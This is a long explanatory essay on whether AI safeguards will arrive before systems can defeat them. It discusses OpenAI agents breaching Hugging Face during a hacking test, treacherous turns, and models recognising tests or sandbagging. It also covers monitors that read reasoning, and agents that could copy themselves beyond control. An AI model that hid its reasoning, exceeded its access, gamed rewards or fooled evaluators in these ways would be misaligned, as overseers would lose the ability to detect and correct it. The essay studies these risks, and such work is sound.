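This estimate is encouraging but probably too optimistic. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the behaviour in this incident. If its current monitors include those improvements, their success is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of failure. The monitors also depend on reasoning that people can read, and Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon showed how easily training can teach a model to leave things out of that reasoning.

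The optimistic case depends on AI agents being late to develop the ability to hide. METR's spring assessment supports this so far, since agents did badly at stealth, among other things.

### People respond to the failures

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to reveal a danger and small enough to recover from. OpenAI itself uses the term for the July attack. It is useful only if people change what they do, and the weeks before the attack are a discouraging example. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

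| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
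| July 5 | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The agents were back on the internet on July 8. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and a day later it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

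Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but used "could have" in the technical report published the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the latter wording a careful verdict. Missing technology doesn't explain the delay, because the alarms worked in June and July. Staff treated them as a software fault, which they repaired, although the agents' behaviour was also a problem.

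OpenAI did much more after the attack. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

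These changes were expensive, and some directly address the causes of the attack. Many extend protections that OpenAI already gave its customers. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software cut a model's tendency to attack the surrounding computers by a factor of more than 100. Optimists can take this as evidence that effective safeguards already exist, but OpenAI had left them off while testing how well its models could hack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

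There are also signs that safeguards are weakening. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether a model had become too dangerous. The company had just said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. OpenAI's technical report describes a separate group of safety leaders who oversee such decisions, so the work may have moved elsewhere. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30 the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. The optimistic case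 requires an agreement like this, but it is still only a proposal.

Governments have moved more slowly. In *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Hashim reports that two members of the US Congress introduced the Frontier Act, a bill on advanced AI, in the week OpenAI disclosed its role. One of them, Lori Trahan, called the attack a "preview of the catastrophic risk this technology can pose". A chronology kept by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which runs to mid-September, includes no new law. It lists a letter from House Democrats with 23 questions, a Senate investigation, a bill to ban superintelligence and a non-binding pledge by more than 100 companies.

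Safeguards could still arrive in time after a slow first response if later failures were also small enough to recover from and people responded better each time. But people would have to learn lessons that apply to more than one kind of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one, and a company that only fixes what went wrong last time remains exposed to different failures.

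### AI helps with safety research before it can defeat control

People may be too slow to keep up by themselves, so many optimists expect AI to do much of the safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith detailed this plan in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next systems safe, judge risks better and hold back development when necessary, which lets them use stronger AI safely. The plan is for the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

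The best time to do this is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the safeguards in place. It is narrower than the window for setting bounds, which also includes earlier years when AI was too weak to help much.

The length of the sweet spot, like the lead of safeguards over capability, depends on doubling times. Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months, and that AI becomes very useful for safety research three doublings before it could defeat the safeguards in place at the time. The sweet spot lasts a year if the safeguards don't improve, and two years if the level of capability they can withstand doubles every eight months. If safety research by AI made that level double every three months, capability would never catch up.

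The sweet spot might not exist, or it might be too short to use. If the generality objection is right, a good safety researcher's skills are also useful for evading control, so AI might pass both levels at once. People also need to get good work out of the systems, which is difficult when they can't tell good safety research from bad. A system that sought power could exploit this by sabotaging safety research while doing honest work on capability. Carlsmith takes all these problems seriously and adds some practical ones, such as companies putting too little money and computing power into safety.

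Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, argue that the plan gets the order wrong because people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. Good's hope for a "docile" machine has the same problem. The sweet spot is meant to avoid this problem, because people could use an untrustworthy system if it had no way to do catastrophic harm and they checked its work. This is a good answer where checking is easy. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates experiments, whose results people can test, from conceptual work, where even experts struggle to agree on what counts as progress. One commenter on the earlier essay also objected that each company has its own sweet spot and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

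Carlsmith associates this kind of plan with the AI control researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, but Greenblatt doubts that people should rely on it. Once AI automates AI research, a year might bring many years' worth of progress, and today's methods would probably not work on the vastly superhuman systems that could result. Safety research by AI might improve the methods in time, and Greenblatt regards this as the main hope of the companies that take the problem seriously. Even so, Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%, and at perhaps 20% even if Anthropic had a three-month lead to spend on caution. Greenblatt thinks two or three years, used well, would lower the risk substantially. By these estimates, which are personal judgements, the plan depends heavily on how long the sweet spot lasts.

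Results from 2026 suggest that AI already helps with well-defined parts of safety research. Anthropic's training on ethical advice worked far better after Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the answers, and OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to attack its test environments and find weaknesses. Research that requires judgement has gone much worse. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

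AI may speed up capability research before it can do much for alignment, because improvements in test scores are easy to check. Carlsmith feared roughly this and called it "uneven capability arrival". METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, suggests that AI is already helping to build more capable AI. In the meantime, AI will probably help most with safety work that a computer can verify, such as finding software flaws and proving that repairs work. This would strengthen limits on what an AI can access much sooner than limits on its motives.

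### Institutions can withhold power

Narayanan and Kapoor propose an approach that depends less on timing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and not from intelligence alone. To be dangerous, a capable system would first have to acquire a great deal of power and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep rising but want to stop systems from acquiring that power.

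Ordinary institutions have many ways to keep an AI agent under control. A bank could let an agent prepare payments but hold each one for an hour so staff can cancel it. An automatic limit could halt the agent if the day's total rose too high, and auditors could examine its record every month. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the bank would lose business to a less careful one. They also expect market forces to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

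The argument rests partly on a prediction that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, a system might persuade the bank's staff to let it bypass safeguards.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a critic, objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is like earlier technologies or that people can control it in the same way. Electricity also spread gradually, but unlike an AI agent, it cannot search for ways around its safeguards. The July attack poses a harder problem because the agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers without permission during an internal test, before any customer, insurer or inspector had a say.

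In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. But they maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that extra money for control would do more good than extra money for alignment. They call for more research, better tools, changes in how companies are run, and laws that make companies liable for what their agents do. They think control can keep up, but only if people invest in it.

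It is less certain that people will invest in safeguards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues for making society more resilient without drastic restrictions on AI, but also discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that institutions can withhold power from the AI systems of the next few years, but a weaker case that institutions will do so.

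### Safety is engineered along with the product

In a 2024 post, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared AI to aircraft. Nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make intercontinental passenger jets safe, he wrote, because the turbojet did not exist yet. Engineers made jets safe as they developed them. If AI is similar, developers need to make each successive system safe, but they don't need a complete theory of safe superintelligence today.

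This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a full solution in advance, but aviation became safe through regulation as well as good engineering. As Lawfare, a site about law and national security, points out, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves each new aeroplane before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how crews maintain it and where it may land. Requiring approval before an AI model's release would not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of it.

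Narayanan and Kapoor describe how companies in early aviation, mining, meatpacking and the steamboat trade competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. They also give a more recent example, self-driving cars, in which safety was an advantage. The cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator took away its licence. The example therefore supports combining engineering with regulation.

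Unlike an aeroplane, an AI system might also look for gaps in its inspection. And after a plane crash other people survive to investigate, whereas some pessimists think the first serious failure of a powerful enough AI system could leave no one able to do so. Engineers do have experience with intelligent opponents, because locks and computer networks have to withstand people trying to defeat them. OpenAI's new design for its research computers allows for the possibility that an attacker takes over any single part, and adds independent layers so that one failure doesn't expose the rest.

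The value of such layers depends on how independent they are. If three layers each fail independently once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But a system skilled enough to defeat one layer may be skilled enough to defeat the others, so the chance of total failure could be much closer to one in a hundred. Aircraft designers also worry about shared faults, but with AI the risk of a shared failure can grow as the system becomes more capable.

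### What the case cannot do without

The case for safeguards arriving in time requires capability to grow slowly enough, relative to safeguards' lead and the speed of response, that people can finish dealing with one failure before a much worse one becomes possible. Growth doesn't have to be strictly gradual, because a sudden improvement would be tolerable if safeguards were far enough ahead. The comparison with aircraft is the easiest part to give up, since it mostly restates the idea that people learn from failures.

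Using AI for safety research and withholding power from AI systems can partly substitute for each other. If institutions could keep power from any system, however capable, people could work on alignment at their own pace. If AI helped make alignment reliable quickly enough, people could safely let some systems have power. With neither, human researchers would have to keep up, without AI's help, with systems that AI was helping to improve.

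Safeguards will arrive in time only if people notice failures and respond to them. Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of three claims: people will notice the important failures, they will respond well, and AI progress will be slow enough for them to do so. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. The case also needs either AI safety research or withholding power to work. If each has an independent 60% chance, the chance that at least one works is 84%, which lowers the chance for the whole case to about 43%. These figures are invented, and the real chances are not independent, since slower progress would make every part of the case more likely. But the example shows how someone can find each claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

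In 2026, OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That was enough time to prevent the attack with safeguards the company already had, but it didn't respond strongly enough to the warning.

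## Why might safeguards arrive too late?

After the July attack, OpenAI could investigate what had gone wrong, repair its monitors and carry on. Pessimists expect that a later failure will leave nobody able to do that. Their case doesn't depend on developers being careless, though carelessness would make it stronger. It has five premises:

1. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that could.
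2. A system that would evade control if it could has a reason to behave well until it can.
3. While AI is easy to change, nobody knows enough to design the right limits. By the time people know enough, AI is hard to change.
4. Limits that hold at one level of ability tend to fail at the next.
5. People come to depend on AI, so withdrawing it becomes costly even if no system resists.

### The first critical try

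Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 essay that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, divides AI development into Before, when a system is too weak to kill everybody or to resist changes to its goals, and After, when it could do both. Developers can run as many tests as they like Before, but they need to know how a system will behave After.

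The discussion in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to the book by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, includes an analogy from the book's online supplement. People who want to know whether their colleague Bob would be a safe dictator of a country might first make him the pretend dictator of a town. But the townspeople can still overpower him, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

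Mistakes can be corrected only while the means of correction still works. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that could receive new software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact. An off switch or a retraining procedure has the same weakness if a fault in the AI system can disable it.

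Barak objects that AI will take on responsibility gradually, with successive models doing the work of an intern, then a manager, then perhaps the mayor of a real town. For the last to take everyone by surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks AI could end in catastrophe, but expects increasingly large failures first, so that people would have "had many shots and missed them all".

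Yudkowsky's defenders reply that nobody denies people can learn from earlier systems, and that the dispute is over whether they will learn enough. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares this to a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent and is told that selling paintings brings in money, which doesn't answer the question.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith points out that a critical try need not be frightening. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but poison is very unlikely. People also got the moon landing right the first time, after practising in conditions similar enough to teach them what they needed. AI does present a first critical try, but this is alarming only if there is some reason to think that practice on weaker systems will be a poor guide.

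Carlsmith also questions whether any single system must ever be able to take over. People might prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist each one. But they may need other AI agents to do it, for example to defend networks against an AI hacker. Those agents could then take over together if they cooperated, or if many of them sought power at about the same time without any agreement. Carlsmith suggests limiting agents' ability to coordinate, at least while they are only somewhat more capable than people. The July attack suggests this will be hard, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents involved separate.

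A system that tries to take over might also get only one chance, since people would respond if it failed, so the odds may not always be against the defenders. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that both sides in a war make decisions they can't take back, and one of them still wins. But defenders might have to stop repeated attempts, and a single loss could be permanent.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

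Bostrom gave one reason to distrust lessons from weaker AI systems. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause accidents at first, then become safer as they become more intelligent. People conclude that more intelligent AI is safer AI. Researchers test a new, more general system in isolation, find that it cooperates, and release it. It then turns against them. In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, a system with the wrong goals cooperates because it is too weak to resist successfully, then stops once it is strong enough.

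A commenter on Barak's essay describes a simple model of how this could happen. A system's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the system will try when it believes the chance has reached 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days. A cautious company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so it tries on day 18. The company would then discover the danger, but at an 18% risk that the takeover would succeed, and it would still have to work out how to fix the system.

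The main objection is that a treacherous turn requires long-term goals and unfailing concealment. METR's spring assessment found little sign of either, and an agent that pursues only an immediate high score, as the July agents mostly did, gains nothing by waiting. Barak adds that companies run many copies of many models. If a thousand copies each had an independent 1% chance of acting too early, at least one would almost certainly do so. But the chances might not be independent, because copies with the same weights could all wait for the same reason.

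Pessimists reply that researchers can study only the schemers they catch. Another participant in the discussion supposes that every scheming system above some level of ability can hide reliably. Systems below that level would be easy to study but might differ from the more capable ones that matter. Just below that level, researchers could not tell whether a new training method had removed the scheming or made the system good enough at hiding it. One remedy would be to create schemers that don't share goals with later models, which would have less reason to wait and might take more risks. Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon was a mild version of this problem.

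The philosopher John Danaher raises a deeper objection in a 2015 paper. He compares Bostrom's defence of AI risk to an argument by sceptical theists, who hold that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God because God may have reasons that people cannot grasp. Similarly, if a dangerous system would behave just as well as a safe one, no amount of good behaviour seems to be evidence that a system is safe.

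This comparison fits a perfect deceiver but not a clumsy one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a schemer, and an honest model always passes a set of tests. If a schemer would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of scheming to about 5%. If a schemer would pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.9%. Good behaviour is therefore useful evidence against scheming while models are bad at hiding it, but this evidence weakens as they get better at hiding, unless the tests improve too.

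Bostrom also describes a turn that can begin without any deception. In his example, a system's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by giving good advice and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Nobody noticed the mistake in the goal earlier because it had led to the same actions as a correct goal would have. This version requires less speculation than one in which a system plots for years, because the agent that learned to go to the coin's old position had the same kind of fault. The system would still need some concealment if people could stop it when it first considered electrodes.

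### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People could easily control a technology in its early years, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the other half of his dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

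Safeguards can be hard to develop early because the AI systems available at the time may reveal little about the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says those models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight.

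The same essay warns that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one in July but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If models first became useful to study in 2025, for example, researchers would have only about two years to study them before they could do damage on that scale.

Amodei's remark is probably too strong, and it suits a company that was building models in 2023. Researchers have learned useful things from small systems, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models and the agent that ignored the coin. But they could not have learned from any 2023 model how hundreds of agents divide up an attack. The remark is therefore more persuasive about behaviour that appears only in capable agents than about alignment research in general.

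Theoretical work might escape the dilemma because people can do it before the technology exists. By 2015, researchers from Wiener to Soares and colleagues had worked out much of the theory of shutdown, before any AI system could resist being shut down. They knew less about what to build. Their theory described agents that ranked outcomes by a score, but companies went on to build systems that learn from human text. It is still unclear how well the proposed designs fit these systems. Theory done in advance seems most useful when its conclusions don't depend on how the system works. Every AI system needs chips, so a switch that cuts power to the chips is relevant to all of them.

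People can understand a danger in time and still fail to put an effective safeguard in place. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive, so they relied on manuals that prohibited those conditions. But the control room didn't display a figure that operators needed to tell whether they were breaking the rule.

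*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why it is hard to have both knowledge of a risk and the ability to control it at the same time. Control requires technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, and the conditions that favour these often conflict with the conditions that favour knowledge. Shen (2026), in an abstract published by the law faculty of the National University of Singapore, argues that AI makes this dilemma worse because it changes rapidly, is opaque and spreads across many sectors. Governments are not compensating by acting early. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most worry more about regulating AI too much than too little.

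Critics of Collingridge say that simply dividing a technology's development into early and late leaves out the middle, when people know something about the technology and can still change it. That describes AI in 2026 fairly well. Collingridge also never thought the dilemma hopeless. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily, and to keep alternatives available, rather than try to predict every harm. For AI, this could mean giving agents access in small steps that a company can reverse, which works only if the company can still reverse them after a mistake.

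### Limits that do not carry over

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The extra 9 megatons were about 600 times the Hiroshima blast, and fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers understood a great deal of nuclear physics, but they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

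Similarly, engineers lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. According to Yudkowsky, the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test parts in a vacuum on Earth and had experience with earlier probes, but neither reproduced the whole flight.

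A limit that works on one AI system could fail on a more capable one that has options its predecessors lacked. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may work until the agent can solve hard problems without writing its reasoning down. A method could also work just as well on the more capable system and still not be good enough. A commenter on Barak's essay imagines that training always leaves a system's goals wrong by the same small amount. A weak system with such goals would be mostly helpful, but one that can rearrange the world might find that an outcome without people suits those goals much better.

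Barak doesn't expect a technique to work one day and fail completely after a short additional training run, as happens in the book's story. If developers measure how well each method works as models grow, they should see it weaken. Højmark and colleagues, for example, could watch reward-seeking grow from one version of o3 to the next. Barak admits developers may find the problem getting worse and have no good solution.

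The trend is useful only if there are enough intermediate steps. An *AI 2027* co-author agrees in the same discussion that progress will be fairly continuous, but expects it to be too fast to include failed takeover attempts that closely resemble a successful one. In such an attempt, a system might scheme against its own company and take over a data centre before people caught it. The co-author would be more hopeful after several of these. The July attack partly resembled such an attempt, but the agents were after test answers and weren't trying to take over OpenAI.

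Passing the first critical try isn't enough either, because each more capable generation is a new one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that the risk has to fall fast enough as well as fall. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1/2 with the first dangerous generation, 1/3 with the next, then 1/4, and so on. The chance of surviving until the risk has fallen to 1/*N* is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/*N*) = 1/*N*

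After ten generations, the chance of survival is 1/11, or about 9%, and it keeps falling towards zero even though each generation is safer than the last. If the risks were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance would be about 55% after ten generations and would never drop below 50%. These figures are invented, and real risks wouldn't be independent, but they show how a company could honestly report steady improvement while the total risk approached 100%.

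The premise is much stronger for some limits than for others. A cap on the data leaving a building doesn't depend on how intelligent the system inside is, though a persuasive system might talk someone into raising it. Automated monitors and limits on a system's motives depend heavily on how the system learns and reasons, so they are the most likely to need replacing with each generation.

### Dependence before resistance

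An insurer has 200 clerks who each settle 20 claims a day. It gives the work to an AI agent, and for the first month it could easily switch the agent off and return the work to the clerks. Two years later, only 20 clerks remain. If the insurer now stopped the agent to investigate a worrying alert, 3,600 claims would go unsettled every day. The manager therefore has a strong reason to treat the alert as a software fault, even though the agent has done nothing to resist being switched off.

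Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Genus and Stirling describe several things that raise it. Large, expensive technologies with long construction times and specialised infrastructure are slow to change. This was true of nuclear power and the space shuttle, and it is also true of big AI data centres. Competition narrows the choices, because firms try to improve the technology everyone expects to win and stop exploring others.

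Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Energy planners tended to assume high demand, since a shortage seemed worse than a surplus. They built more power stations, and the expected demand appeared as consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply. A company that has built data centres for expected demand has a similar reason to find more work for AI.

Dependence can also lower standards. A participant in the discussion of Barak's essay suggests that people tolerate more misconduct from a model if it adds correspondingly more value, and gives OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as examples. Bostrom expected something like this among researchers, who would feel they had invested too much to pull back just as their work was about to succeed.

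People sometimes withdraw technology they rely on. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash. Airlines lost a great deal of money but kept flying, because they had other aircraft. The insurer could likewise keep a second AI supplier and enough trained clerks for urgent claims. This would be expensive, and a rival that didn't do it would have lower costs. A second supplier would also help little if both models had the same fault. Still, the premise describes a choice firms and governments are making, so it is the easiest of the five for them to prevent.

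For now, dependence on AI mostly makes people slower to respond. It becomes more dangerous if they need AI to control AI. Carlsmith expects that defending a network against a superhuman AI hacker, or supervising an AI assistant whose work nobody understands, may require an equally capable AI agent. In that case, a government that switched off all such agents would also remove its own defences.

### Where the two cases conflict

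Optimists can accept that there will be a first critical try. Even gradual growth can lead to one, because systems that cannot take over are eventually followed by systems that can. Carlsmith thinks some group of agents will probably become able to take over if development continues unabated, but still regards the chance of success on the first critical try as an open question.

The treacherous turn and the claim that weak systems fail visibly first conflict only if systems learn to hide before they do anything worth noticing. If they learn later, both sides should expect a period of clumsy failures like those of 2026, so these failures don't settle the dispute. If failures then became rarer, a simple count would not show whether developers had fixed the causes or systems had learned to hide the failures.

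Collingridge's dilemma partly supports LeCun's view that engineers make a machine safe while they develop it, since it also implies that they could not have known enough beforehand. But the optimistic case also requires that people can act on what they learn, and the dilemma implies that this is difficult by then. Dependence on AI could also prevent people from acting. It undermines the plan to withhold power from AI as well, unless institutions follow that plan before they have handed the power over.

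The sharpest disagreement is over whether limits that work on one generation of AI will work on the next. Learning from failures and using today's AI to make tomorrow's safe both require the lessons of one generation to remain mostly true of the next. If they do, the first critical try calls for great care but may well succeed. Otherwise, safeguards could arrive too late even if no system ever schemes and every company responds to its failures. Dependence on AI could also leave people unable to withdraw from it, whatever the systems are trying to do and even if alignment turned out to be easy, though this would be a passive loss of control rather than a takeover.

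## What would show that it is too late to set limits?

A catastrophe would show that limits had come too late, but that evidence would then be of little use. People who think it is already too late and people who think there is still time both need earlier evidence. The evidence to look for depends on what makes it too late to set limits: tests can stop being informative, a system can become able to defeat its safeguards, shutting it down can become too disruptive, or a loss of control can become irreversible.

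### Four closings at one port

Suppose a port uses an AI agent to plan the movements of ships, cranes and lorries. Every month the managers run the agent in a simulated port and give it chances to exceed its permissions. Later, the agent becomes able to tell the simulation from the real port. It may be as well behaved as before, but the managers can no longer tell from their tests whether it is.

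In summer, an upgrade makes the agent capable of getting past the port's monitors and account limits. It doesn't try to, and nothing changes on the docks, but from then on the port depends on the agent's good conduct.

A year later the last human planners have left. The managers can still switch the agent off, but if they did, ships would queue at sea and shops would run short within days, so they would do it only in an extreme emergency.

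Finally, the agent might start copies of itself on computers that the managers don't know about. Switching off the original would then leave the copies running. If nobody could ever find and stop them, the loss of control would be irreversible.

The opportunities to set limits could close in a different order. A port can come to depend on an agent too weak to defeat its safeguards, and an agent may be able to defeat its safeguards while tests still measure it accurately. Only the escape of the copies resembles the disaster people imagine, and even that might go unnoticed for a while.

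In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. That could happen years before any system seizes power. At the port, it might be the day the last planner leaves, if nobody would ever pay to rebuild the team. The idea is a useful warning against waiting for visible trouble, but people can seldom identify the date until it has passed, because it depends on what they would later be willing to do.

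The agent's summer upgrade puts the port in what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability, because it would now take only a trigger for the agent to cause a loss of control. They think society will probably reach this state with advanced AI and would then have to hold it in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. The state is not yet a point of no return, because managers who discover it can still take away some of the agent's access if they are willing to accept what the port would lose.

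### Tests that a model can recognise

A test loses its value if the model recognises it and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

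Later in 2025 Anthropic reported that, in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test. This figure excludes cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests, the model behaved worse in some cases, so its good results were partly due to that recognition. In early 2026 Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. It had found no egregious misconduct, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further work. The November study in METR's *Notes* suggests that models have since become even better at spotting alignment tests.

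The effect on what a clean result means can be calculated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system can and would evade control, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would evade control and 800 would not:

| Share of evaders the test catches | Evaders caught | Evaders that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes would evade control |
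|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| 10% (the system recognises the test) | 20 | 180 | 800 | 18.4% |

A clean result on a good test lowers the chance from 20% to 2.4%, but only to 18.4% if the system recognises the test. A second, independent test that caught 90% would lower the 2.4% to about 0.2%, but a system that recognised the first test will probably recognise the second as well, so adding tests may not help.

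Under these assumptions a failed test is still conclusive, because only systems that would evade control fail. Tests could therefore still reveal danger long after a pass had stopped being reassuring. But false alarms do occur, since a model can also mistake the real world for a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's review of its test runs. Claude Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, but it had a live internet connection. The model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real and was "not okay", then decided that the setting was staged and went ahead. Its code ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. A model that misbehaves because it thinks the setting is staged might have held back if it had believed the setting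 was real, so evaluation awareness can make bad results harder to interpret too.

Evaluators can check whether time to set limits is running out by measuring how often their tests catch models with hidden goals. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to discover it. If the second group discovers a smaller share of these goals with each generation of models, the tests are becoming less useful. A large gap between a model's behavior in tests and the behavior monitors observe in use would be further evidence. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators rely on tests of what models do rather than tests that ask models about themselves. They also warn that monitoring after release is necessary but not sufficient, since people may be unable to detect the most serious incidents or recover from them.

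### The argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that a developer can make. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if it tried. A control argument is that the safeguards around the system would stop it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not try to cause one, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need the arguments later in this list as their systems become more powerful.

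Inability is the most reassuring argument because it requires no assumptions about the model's motives. For example, a model that can't write a working program can't sabotage one. Evaluators support the argument by showing that the model fails at dangerous tasks even with good tools and extra training.

The argument no longer holds once the model succeeds at the tasks, but it can also break down sooner. A model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Or it might do so well on the available tests that nobody can say what it would fail at. In either case, evaluators can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, even though they haven't shown that it is.

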